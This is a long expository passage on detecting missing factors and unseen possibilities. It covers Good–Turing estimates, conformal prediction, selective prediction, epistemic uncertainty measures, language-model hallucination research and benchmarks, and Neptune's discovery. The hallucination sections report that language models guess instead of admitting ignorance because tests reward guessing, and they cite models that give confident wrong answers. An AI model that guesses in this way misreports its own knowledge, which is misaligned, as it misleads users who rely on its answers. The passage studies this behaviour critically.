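The calculation assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The next patient will be the clinic's 1,000th, and that patient's disease is new exactly when it occurs only once among the 1,000. Each of the 1,000 patients was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one has a new disease equals the expected share of patients whose disease occurs once in the full set. The share among the 999 patients seen so far is a close approximation, 49/999, or about 4.9%.

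This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If n is the number of cases and M₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is M₁/n. It estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen. One can check the logic by hiding each of the 999 records in turn and looking for its disease among the other 998. In 49 cases, none of the other records would contain that disease.

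The estimate gives the catch-all a probability without a list of what it contains. It does not depend on how easily anyone can imagine a new disease, so it avoids the mistake people made with the car.

### A joker for unseen labels

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single answer, and the set is built to contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method uses a model to score how badly the true label fits the input in each of a sample of labelled cases. With 999 cases, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the cutoff 90% of the time.

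The argument assumes that the true label is among the candidates. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, point out that in practice the candidates are the labels seen so far, so a set built from them can never contain a new label. Coverage therefore cannot exceed one minus the probability of a new label.

In their example, labels come from a Dirichlet process, a standard model with infinitely many possible labels. After n cases, the chance that the next label is new is θ/(θ + n), where θ is a fixed number that controls how varied the labels are. With θ = 100 and n = 100, the chance is 50%, so sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time contain it at most 50% of the time. The model also shows what a principled catch-all could look like, since the probability of something new shrinks as cases accumulate. With θ = 100,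 it falls to 10% after 900 cases, but someone still has to choose θ.

Xie and colleagues' method does not require a choice of θ. It tests the hypothesis that the next label is new with a p-value, a number that is small when the data count against a hypothesis:

(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

For the clinic, the p-value is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%. The added ones count the next case. If its label is new, 50 of the 1,000 cases have a label that occurs only once, and the p-value is their share.

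Xie and colleagues prove that, for any threshold u, the probability that the label is new and the p-value is at or below u is at most u. In the proof, the complete set of cases is in random order. If more than a share u of the cases have labels that occur only once, the p-value is above u whenever the last label is new. If the share is u or less, the probability that the last case has such a label is at most u.

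The prediction set can also include a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. The method leaves the joker out when the p-value is small enough. A further test allows it to return the joker alone when the evidence suggests that none of the known labels is right. The set can therefore fail by missing a label already seen, leaving out the joker when the label is new, or returning only the joker when the label is not new. The user divides the permitted error rate of, say, 10% among these three errors, and the set then contains the right label, or the joker if that label is new, at least 90% of the time. The guarantee needs only exchangeable data and a division fixed in advance.

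Suppose the clinic allows a 5% chance of missing a known disease and a 5% chance of wrongly omitting the joker. Its p-value is 5%, so it omits the joker for every patient. If 99 diseases had each occurred once, the p-value would be 10%, and every patient's set would include the joker. A p-value based only on this count is the same for every patient, so it does not show which patient has the new disease.

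Xie and colleagues also use the inputs to separate the patients. They score how closely each patient resembles those whose diseases occur repeatedly. They then count how many of the 49 patients with a disease seen once score at least as high as the new patient. If nine do, the p-value is (9 + 1)/1,000, or 1%. It ranges from 0.1%, if the new patient scores higher than all 49, to 5%.

This comparison nearly supplies the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires for a catch-all hypothesis. If the next patient's disease is new, that patient is exchangeable with the patients whose diseases occur only once, so those patients indicate what a new disease tends to look like. Salmon's difficulty remains for a single question, such as which theory of gravity is true, because there is no similar collection of cases.

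Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, aiming for 80% coverage. When there were few photographs to learn from, ordinary conformal sets missed the target because many test faces belonged to people absent from the data. The sets with a joker reached the target, and included the joker less often as the number of photographs rose from 2,000 to 6,000. This version, which performed best, uses the data to divide up the permitted error, so the exact guarantee does not apply to it.

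The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. In simulations where new labels were very rare, the method always left out the joker and so never covered an unseen label. It still met its overall target because so few cases had unseen labels.

### When the count misleads

A clinic that opens a branch in another country, or faces an epidemic, will see new diseases at a rate that its old records do not predict. The data are no longer exchangeable, so neither the Good–Turing estimate nor the joker guarantee applies. Xie and colleagues mention classes that are rare or absent in the original sample but common later, and leave them to future work. The problem is serious because changes in circumstances often bring new possibilities.

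The estimate also depends on someone recognising a new kind when it appears. M₁ counts labels, so a new disease that doctors record as influenza adds nothing to it. If they made the same mistake with every new disease, the estimate would fall towards zero as the records grew, and the clinic would appear to have encountered every disease.

A missing variable never appears as a new label. The gene-blind model's records contain only two labels, "recovers" and "stays ill", with about 500 patients each. Neither label occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and after 999 patients the p-value is 1/1,000, the lowest possible. Both figures are right about outcomes, since the next patient will recover or stay ill, but neither indicates that a variable is missing.

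### Missing mass in language models

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used the same count to study why language models hallucinate, or generate plausible falsehoods. They considered arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. Such facts can't be inferred from a general rule, so a model can learn them only from its training data. The missing mass is then the probability of meeting a fact that the training data do not contain, and its Good–Turing estimate is the share of facts in the data that occur exactly once.

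Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, roughly, it generates each kind of statement as often as it occurs in real text. Such a model must give about as much probability to unseen statements as unseen facts have in real text. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. If unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 99%:

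hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

For facts about lunches, there are enormously many possible falsehoods and n is large, so the last two terms are tiny. If half of these facts occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate about half the time when it generates statements about lunches. References to published articles usually occur many times, so the theorem does not imply that a model will invent them.

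The sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extends the bound to models that receive a question and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts occur once in the training data, a model straight from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after further training because most tests reward guessing, giving a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance.

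A model that invents a birthday lacks a fact but not necessarily a concept, because its option set includes every possible date. The theorem therefore explains errors that come from ordinary ignorance, but it does not address missing factors.

Other researchers count a model's own answers to a single question. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example with 15 responses that express six different meanings, three of which occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next response would have a new meaning is therefore 3/15, or 20%, and the true figure in the example is 21%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as different answers inflates the number seen once, and that samples grouped by the wording of the prompt are not exchangeable.

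In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) turn these counts into prediction sets. Their method repeats a question to the model until another answer would no longer noticeably reduce the missing mass. It then forms a set from the answers, and adds the label "Everything Else" if the right answer may well not be among them. Noorani and colleagues set the threshold for this using questions with known answers, so that the sets include the right answer at a chosen rate.

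"Everything Else" covers answers the model would give if asked more often and answers it cannot represent, but the count reflects only the first kind. If a model gives the same answer 15 times, its estimated missing mass is zero, even if the right answer depends on something it does not represent. The coverage guarantee still holds on average, because the questions with known answers show how often the model fails overall, though not which of its repeated answers are wrong because of a missing factor.

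## Does low confidence reveal a missing factor?

Counting past surprises can show how often a model fails overall. To find individual answers that are likely to be wrong, developers usually look at the model's confidence and have it decline to answer when confidence is low. But a missing factor doesn't always lower the model's confidence, so this method can't be relied on to protect the patients in the drug example.

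### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model produces an answer with a confidence score, such as the probability it assigns to that answer. It gives the answer only if the score reaches a preset threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its performance is measured by the share of questions it answers and the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a calibrated model is given 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident on 400 of them, 80% confident on 300 and 55% confident on the other 300. If it answers everything, it makes 20 + 60 + 135 = 215 errors, or 21.5%. If it answers only when it is at least 70% confident, it answers 700 questions and gets 80 wrong, or 11.4%. With a threshold of 90%, it answers 400 and gets 20 wrong, or 5%.

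The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold, in papers of 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an abstention costs a, and a wrong answer costs w. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. The model should answer when this is less than a, which gives:

p > 1 − a/w

If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the penalty for an abstention, the threshold is 90%. In the example, with a penalty of 1 per abstention, the total penalty is 2,150 for answering everything and 1,000 for abstaining on everything. It is 1,100 with the 70% threshold (800 for errors and 300 for abstentions) and 800 with the 90% threshold (200 for errors and 600 for abstentions).

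Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right, given the inputs the machine receives. If that holds, no other rule using the same inputs has a lower average loss. The gene-blind model meets this assumption. Its threshold is already the best available without data on the gene, so adjusting it won't reveal that a factor is missing.

### The share of carriers sets the confidence

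In the drug example, half of all patients carry a variant that cuts the recovery rate from 90% to 10%. Now let the share of carriers be s. The calibrated forecast for a model with no variable for the gene is:

P(recovers) = 0.1s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.8s

Suppose the model answers only when it is at least 80% confident.

| Share of carriers | Forecast of recovery | Model's answer | Patients for whom the answer is usually wrong |
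|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | Recovers | None |
| 5% | 86% | Recovers | Carriers |
| 50% | 50% | Abstains | None |
| 95% | 14% | Stays ill | Non-carriers |

If 50% of patients carry the gene, the model gives everyone a 50% chance of recovery and abstains. If 5% carry it, the model predicts recovery for everyone with 86% confidence. Out of 1,000 patients, 45 of the 50 carriers and 95 of the 950 others stay ill. The model is wrong 140 times, which matches the 14% error rate its confidence implies, so an audit of its overall error rate would find no problem. A model that used the gene as an input would have made 100 errors.

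A model can therefore lack a factor and still be confident. Low confidence doesn't show that a factor is missing either, since a model that lacks nothing can be at 50% for a fair coin or an untested patient. The gene-blind model's confidence depends on how common the variant is in the population, and is the same for carriers and non-carriers. With the 80% threshold, it abstains for everyone if the share of carriers is between 12.5% and 87.5%, and for nobody outside that range. Carriers of a rare variant are the worst off, because their rarity is what makes the model confident about them.

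Leaving out the gene does lower the model's confidence compared with a model that has it, from 90% to 86% when 5% of patients are carriers, and from 90% to 50% when half are. Low confidence could therefore point to a missing factor, but only if one also knew how confident a better-informed predictor would be. For example, if specialists at the same hospital predicted recovery correctly nine times in ten, a model that was only 50% confident would be worth investigating.

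### Disagreement among models with the same variables

A single score mixes several kinds of uncertainty, so researchers have looked for measures that isolate the epistemic part. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, mentions two common ones. The first is the variance of predictions across a deep ensemble, which consists of several neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The second is the mutual information between the parameters and the outcome in a Bayesian model, which spreads probability over many possible parameter settings. Both measure how much the models in a collection disagree.

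Mutual information uses entropy, which for a forecast p of a yes-or-no outcome is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. The measure is then:

disagreement = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

Suppose one model forecasts 90% and another 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each forecast alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models forecast 50%, the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is attributed to chance.

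An ensemble of models with no data on the gene lacks the concept the answer depends on. All its members learn from the same columns for age, weight and blood pressure, and with enough records they all forecast about 50%. If only 5% of patients are carriers, they all forecast about 86%, including for the carriers.

The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result for Bayesian models in 1966. Suppose none of the hypotheses a model considers is true. Under fairly mild conditions, as data accumulate, the probability concentrates on the hypothesis or hypotheses closest to the truth. If P is the true distribution of outcomes y and P_θ is the distribution under hypothesis θ, the closest hypothesis is the one that minimises:

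Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P_θ(y)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions match. If each hypothesis gives every patient the same chance of recovery θ, the closest value of θ is 0.9 − 0.8s. That value describes the patients as a group perfectly, but no patient has a 50% or 86% chance of recovery once the gene is taken into account.

Confidence can be high even when the closest hypotheses considered are badly wrong. Suppose a doctor considers only two possible recovery rates, 25% and 75%, and starts with even odds, but the true rate is 50%. Each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each failure to recover divides them by three. If 55 of 100 patients recover, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of 75%. If 45 recover, the odds are equally strong in favour of 25%. Deviations of this size are ordinary in a sample of 100,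 so the doctor will typically become almost certain of one wrong rate, and may well become almost certain of the other after the next few hundred patients.

Ensembles do detect some gaps. Members trained on ten patients would disagree, and so might members trained on adults when the patient is a child. Real records probably also contain traces of most missing factors. If the variant were more common in some regions, a few members might use the patient's address while others ignored it, and their disagreement would hint at the gap. But with more data, all the members would learn to use the address in the same way, and the disagreement would fade even though the gene was still missing.

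In *DEUP* (2021), Salem Lahlou and colleagues argued that variance among a model's possible parameters, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, misses the ignorance that comes from a misspecified model. They train a second model to predict the first one's errors, then subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. In 2025, Sebastián Jiménez, Mira Jürgens and Willem Waegeman argued that existing methods largely ignore model bias, the systematic error of a model that cannot fit the truth. In their experiments, the methods could give misleadingly low estimates of epistemic uncertainty for strongly biased models, because they counted the errors from bias as aleatoric.

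These corrections help when a model makes poor use of its inputs, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve, but they don't help the model that has no data on the gene. Lahlou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between a predictor's error and the error of the best possible predictor. Given only age, weight and blood pressure, the best possible predictor also forecasts 50%, so the gap is zero.

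Manchingal instead uses a more expressive network, which can assign weight to sets of classes as well as to single ones. In the drug example, it could put weight on "recovers or stays ill" without dividing it between the two, which would distinguish an uncommitted prediction from one of a fifty-fifty split. But a thousand records in which half the patients recovered are good evidence for a fifty-fifty split, so they give no reason to leave the weight undivided.

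### Language models' estimates of their own success

A language model might do better than the gene-blind model, because it was trained on so much text about what people do and don't know. Much of the research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and estimate the probability that it was true.

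Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated there. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, or a useful hint for a mathematics problem. So the estimate depends on the information in the prompt, not only on the topic.

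When the researchers replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even their largest model was biased against choosing it. The models therefore handled a catch-all option badly when all the ordinary options were listed in the question. These were 2022 models, and later ones may do better.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) get a similar estimate without training. They ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately, then measure the probability it gives to "yes" before it replies. Their full method combines these measurements from many of the network's layers and several positions in the question. With Phi-3, a small model, the method ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't about 65% of the time on trivia and 61% on science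 questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chen and colleagues count a question as within a model's knowledge boundary if the model's most probable answer is right. A forgotten date, an arithmetic slip and a missing concept all put a question outside the boundary. The definition suits their purpose of deciding when a model should look something up or pass the question to a larger model. But even a score that predicted this boundary perfectly would not show why the model was about to fail.

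A third approach, semantic entropy, compares a model's answers with each other. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and compute the entropy over the groups. Ten replies with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit. Grouping keeps uncertainty about wording from being counted as uncertainty about the answer.

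Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model might answer differently on another try. They explicitly exclude errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. A missing factor can cause either kind of error. If a model chose its answers at random to match a forecast of 86%, the semantic entropy would be about 0.58 bits for every patient, carrier or not. If it always gave the more probable answer, the semantic entropy would be zero.

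### Scores that reward or punish guessing

Even a model with a good internal estimate of its chances may not abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that models learn to guess from tests, proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering has a better expected score than abstaining, as in Chow's rule. The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. If there is no penalty, as in most tests, the best threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

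One widely used benchmark does penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), contains factual questions from many fields and gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The threshold for answering is therefore a 50% chance of being right. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

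The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

Models can reach nearly the same overall score in very different ways. The table uses September 2026 figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, from Artificial Analysis (2026). The shares of wrong answers, and the scores for the two Claude models, are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

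| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Leaving partial answers aside, Argon answered about 58% of the questions and got 13% of those wrong, while Astra answered 82% and got 23% of those wrong. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Argon would score about 28, Astra about 6 and Fable 5.1 about −4, although the models might have guessed less under that rule.

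In October 2026 the company replaced many of the questions because they had become too easy or were public, so the new figures are not comparable with the old (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for a time with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, and Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. OpenAI's newer models guess far more. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in mid-November, gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2.

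Some current models abstain on nearly all the questions they would otherwise get wrong, while some of the most knowledgeable ones still guess on more than half. Argon's 4% shows that a language model can recognise the limits of its factual recall. But the benchmark records only that a model abstained, not whether it had forgotten a date or had no concept of what the question was about.

### Using a larger model to label a smaller model's doubts

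Low confidence may be informative only when compared with the confidence of a better-informed predictor. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger language model as that predictor. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. A model can be unsure of the next token because it lacks a fact, or because many continuations would be equally good. For example, only "Sweden" correctly completes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of ...", while "Sweden has beautiful ..." could continue with "lakes", "landscapes" or "cities".

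The researchers ran a small model and a large one, such as the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA, on the same text. When the small model was unsure about a token but the large one was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, because it disappeared in a model that had learned more. If the large model was not nearly certain either, they put the token in the other class. In a passage on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for instance, the small model was unsure whether the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, was "Max", "Arnold" or "Albert", but the large model was much surer.

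They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict these labels from the small model alone. To stop a probe from relying only on how unsure the small model was, they trained each one on tokens within a narrow range of uncertainty. The probes were almost perfect on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the models' training data. They also worked well, without further training, on computer code, foreign-language text and forum posts.

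A small model's predictions for two tokens can have the same entropy, and a probe can still tell which token a larger model would have predicted with near certainty. This is the best evidence so far that a network can contain information about the kind of uncertainty it has that its confidence doesn't show. Ahdritz and colleagues say they don't know what the probes pick up. A plausible explanation is that the small model represents what sort of word should come next. For example, "supervised by" should be followed by a person's name, and normally only one name is correct.

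A model can have that signal without lacking any concept. The small model presumably has the concepts of a doctoral supervisor and a first name, and lacks only a fact about Oppenheimer. The label is the same for a missing fact and a missing concept, because in both cases the larger model is confident and the smaller one is not. To test whether probes can distinguish the two cases, researchers would need tokens for which they already knew whether the small model lacked a fact or a concept.

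The design also leaves out confident mistakes, since it considers only tokens on which the small model is unsure. The forecast of 86% for a carrier might therefore never enter the data. The design also depends on what the larger model has learned. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss doubts the two models share, and suggest using a still larger model. That works for facts that appear somewhere in the training text, but it would not help with a gene that nobody had discovered when the text was written, because no model of any size would have learned about it.

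Even a larger model that knew about the gene might not produce the right label. If the text gave the patient's test result, the large model would forecast 90% or 10%, which is more certain than 50% but still leaves considerable doubt. The binary scheme labels a token "epistemic" only when the large model has little uncertainty left about it, so uncertainty that comes partly from ignorance and partly from chance could be put in the other class.

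Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs no larger model. It inserts a possible answer into the prompt and then repeats the question. Suppose a model is split between Sweden and Norway for the location of Vänern. If the inserted sentence is "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", a model that treats the question as having one right answer should shift strongly towards Sweden. It should shift towards Norway if the sentence names Norway instead. But "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" is only one of many ways to complete "Sweden has beautiful", so after seeing it the model can still give substantial probability to other words. The test inserts each of the model's likely answers in turn and takes the lowest resulting entropy. A low value suggests that the original uncertainty was epistemic.

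The first test of the idea used a small network trained on artificial questions. Some questions had a fixed answer, others had a new random answer each time, and a marker in each question indicated which kind it was. The network started at 50% on unfamiliar questions of both kinds. After seeing an answer, it updated only on the questions with fixed answers.

On real text, which has no such marker, the results were weaker. Given one random token from each class, the test ranked the pair correctly about 70% of the time for LLaMA models, compared with 55% for entropy alone. It failed on Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt. The researchers say their classifiers still miss too many cases to be practical on realistic data.

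For a missing variable, the test would probably give the wrong result even if it worked exactly as designed. Suppose a gene-blind language model has read thousands of records in which patients of the same age, weight and blood pressure sometimes recover and sometimes don't. If it is shown one such record that ends in "recovers" and then an identical one without an ending, the chance of recovery it predicts should stay near 50%, because it has read many identical records with different outcomes. The test would therefore class its uncertainty as chance. If the larger model was gene-blind too, its label would also be chance.

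## Can a pattern of errors show that a factor is missing?

A large set of a model's errors can sometimes show that it lacks a factor, which can't be seen from its confidence in a single answer. A missing factor still affects outcomes, so cases that share it tend to turn out alike. Someone who compares the model's predictions with enough outcomes can notice this pattern without knowing what the factor is.

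### Two outcomes for each patient

Suppose the illness in the drug example comes back, so doctors treat every patient twice, and the result of one treatment doesn't affect the other. If every patient really had the 50% chance that the gene-blind model forecasts, both treatments would succeed for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients. But half are carriers, who recover 10% of the time, and the rest recover 90% of the time, so the actual figure is:

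0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 41%

The excess of 16 percentage points equals the variance of the hidden recovery rates, the 0.16 of uncertainty that a gene test would remove. This is no coincidence. If p is a patient's true chance of recovery, the share of patients who recover twice is the average of p², so:

P(recovers twice) − P(recovers)² = E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p)

The left side contains only outcomes, so someone who has never heard of genes can calculate it. Among 100 patients, the model without genes predicts about 25 double recoveries, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 34, but about 41 occur.

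The test also works when the variant is rare and the model is confident. If 5% of patients are carriers, the model forecasts an 86% chance of recovery, so about 20 patients in 1,000 should stay ill both times (0.14² ≈ 2%). In fact about 50 do, and about 40 of them are carriers.

One outcome per patient is not enough to show that a model is missing a factor. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. The model might give a set of scans a 50% chance because they are all ambiguous, or because it can't tell the bones that clearly need a cast from those that clearly don't. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but agree on all of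 the clear ones.

Two outcomes per patient show only the variance of the hidden rates. A variance of 0.16 around 50% would also fit a population in which 32% of patients always recover, 32% never do and 36% have an even chance. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k outcomes per case give good estimates of the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Four outcomes per patient would distinguish the two populations here, because all four treatments would succeed for 32.8% of patients in the original population and 34.3% in the alternative. Detecting this difference would take several thousand patients.

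*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check for models that predict a range of possible probabilities for each case. The check groups cases with the same predicted range and tests whether the outcome's frequency in each group matches the middle of that range. The gene-blind model would pass with any range that averaged 50%, however wide or narrow.

### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues turned the comparison of pairs into a training method. Their model learns from two independent answers to each question, and can look at the first answer while predicting the second. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. The amount the model gains by looking therefore measures what it was missing:

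variance = P(answer) × [P(same answer again, after seeing it once) − P(answer)]

In the drug example, the chance of a second recovery after a first is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. For a fair coin, the variance is zero because seeing one toss doesn't help predict the next.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, this variance equals the average squared gap between its forecast and the true probability. The proof makes no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. For example, if the variance is 0.0001, the true probability is within 4.5 percentage points of the forecast in at least 95% of such cases. The model needs pairs only in training. Afterwards, it can treat its own guess as if it came from an expert and measure how much the prediction changes.

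The first experiment used small photographs, some of them ambiguous, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict the share of people who chose each label. With so many labels per photograph, the researchers could closely approximate the model's true squared error and compare it with the model's own estimate. The best paired model estimated 0.054, and the true figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated 0.014 from its members' disagreement, but its true error was 0.053.

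The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding classes. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. The paired model estimated its error at 0.153, and the true figure was 0.150. The ensemble's members presumably all failed in much the same way, so their disagreement did not reveal the failure.

In the second experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in its training than late ones. It had not learned digit 2,506. When given a statement that this digit is spelled "seven", it became about ten times as likely to repeat the statement, while a statement that the digit is even became twice as likely. Both changes are about right for a model with no information about the digit, since one digit in ten is a seven and half are even.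 Filtering answers by the size of this increase led to false statements about as often as other common filters did, or less often.

The third experiment comes closest to a case of a missing factor. An agent in a simple game can take a shortcut across a frozen lake, but the ice has an unsafe patch that moves from one episode to the next. The expert demonstrations always avoid the patch, while the model can see it only half the time. A model that only imitated the experts would sometimes walk onto the patch when it was hidden. The paired model learned from pairs of demonstrations with the patch in the same place. When it couldn't see the patch, the researchers' method rejected every path across the lake and chose a route that was always safe.

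The game's model still had the concept of an unsafe patch, because it had seen one in half the episodes. The theorem covers any cases that the model treats alike, for whatever reason, so a large variance can show that something is missing but not whether it is a concept, a fact or only a view of the ice.

The second answer must also depend at least partly on the missing factor. Suppose the two answers were forecasts by doctors who had never heard of the variant, instead of actual recoveries. If both doctors guessed at random, their guesses would match no more often than chance, and the variance would be zero. Pairs of human answers can reveal a concept that people have and a model lacks, but not one that everybody lacks.

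### Regular errors and the discovery of Neptune

Doctors often can't treat the same patient twice under the same conditions, but they may be able to find a pattern across patients. If a model leaves nothing out, its residuals (the differences between outcomes and predictions) should look like noise. But the residuals of the model that omits the gene would tend to have the same sign within a family, because a carrier's siblings are more likely to be carriers too.

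Astronomers found Neptune by studying errors in the predicted positions of Uranus. Alexis Bouvard published tables of these predictions in 1821, and Uranus gradually departed from them. Bouvard suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

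In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory, and he again proposed an unseen planet, but there was none. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, general relativity. In the early twentieth century, Percival Lowell attributed the remaining irregularities in Uranus's orbit to a planet beyond Neptune. They largely disappeared decades later, when a space probe provided a better figure for Neptune's mass. Similar discrepancies thus came from a missing planet, a wrong law and a wrong measurement.

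Mercury's orbit is a better example of a missing concept than Neptune, because Le Verrier already had the concept of a planet when he predicted Neptune. For more than fifty years, astronomers knew that something was wrong with their account of Mercury's orbit, and by how much, but nobody had the concept that would explain the error. This form of awareness of unawareness is much more useful than a general belief that one must lack some concept.

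### Correlations that point to a hidden cause

Different measurements of the same patients can also reveal a factor that nobody measured. Suppose a clinic scores four symptoms, A, B, C and D, and an unknown enzyme makes all four worse. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between two symptoms is the product of their correlations with the enzyme. If the correlations with the enzyme are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.6 for D, then the correlation between A and B is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the correlation between C and D is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

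Four symptoms can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. With a single hidden cause, all three products equal 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6. Statisticians call the difference between two such products a tetrad, and say it vanishes when the products are equal.

The table compares this with a case in which one hidden cause affects A and B, another affects C and D, and the two causes have a correlation of 0.5.

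| Product of correlations | One hidden cause | Two hidden causes |
|---|---|---|
| AB × CD | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.302 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.302 |
| AC × BD | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.302 | 0.315 × 0.24 = 0.076 |
| AD × BC | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.302 | 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.076 |

With two causes, only one of the three equalities holds. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) uses such differences to work out which measurements share a hidden cause. The pattern doesn't always show how many causes there are, because all three equalities also hold if one hidden cause affects three of the symptoms and a second affects the fourth.

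They would also hold if one of the symptoms caused the other three, with no hidden factor. But if A were the cause, the correlation between B and C would be the product of their correlations with A, 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.45. It is 0.56, and similar calculations rule out B, C and D. Many methods for finding causes look for correlations that disappear when another measured variable is held fixed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a tetrad can vanish while all the measurements remain correlated, so a vanishing tetrad can provide evidence where those methods find little.

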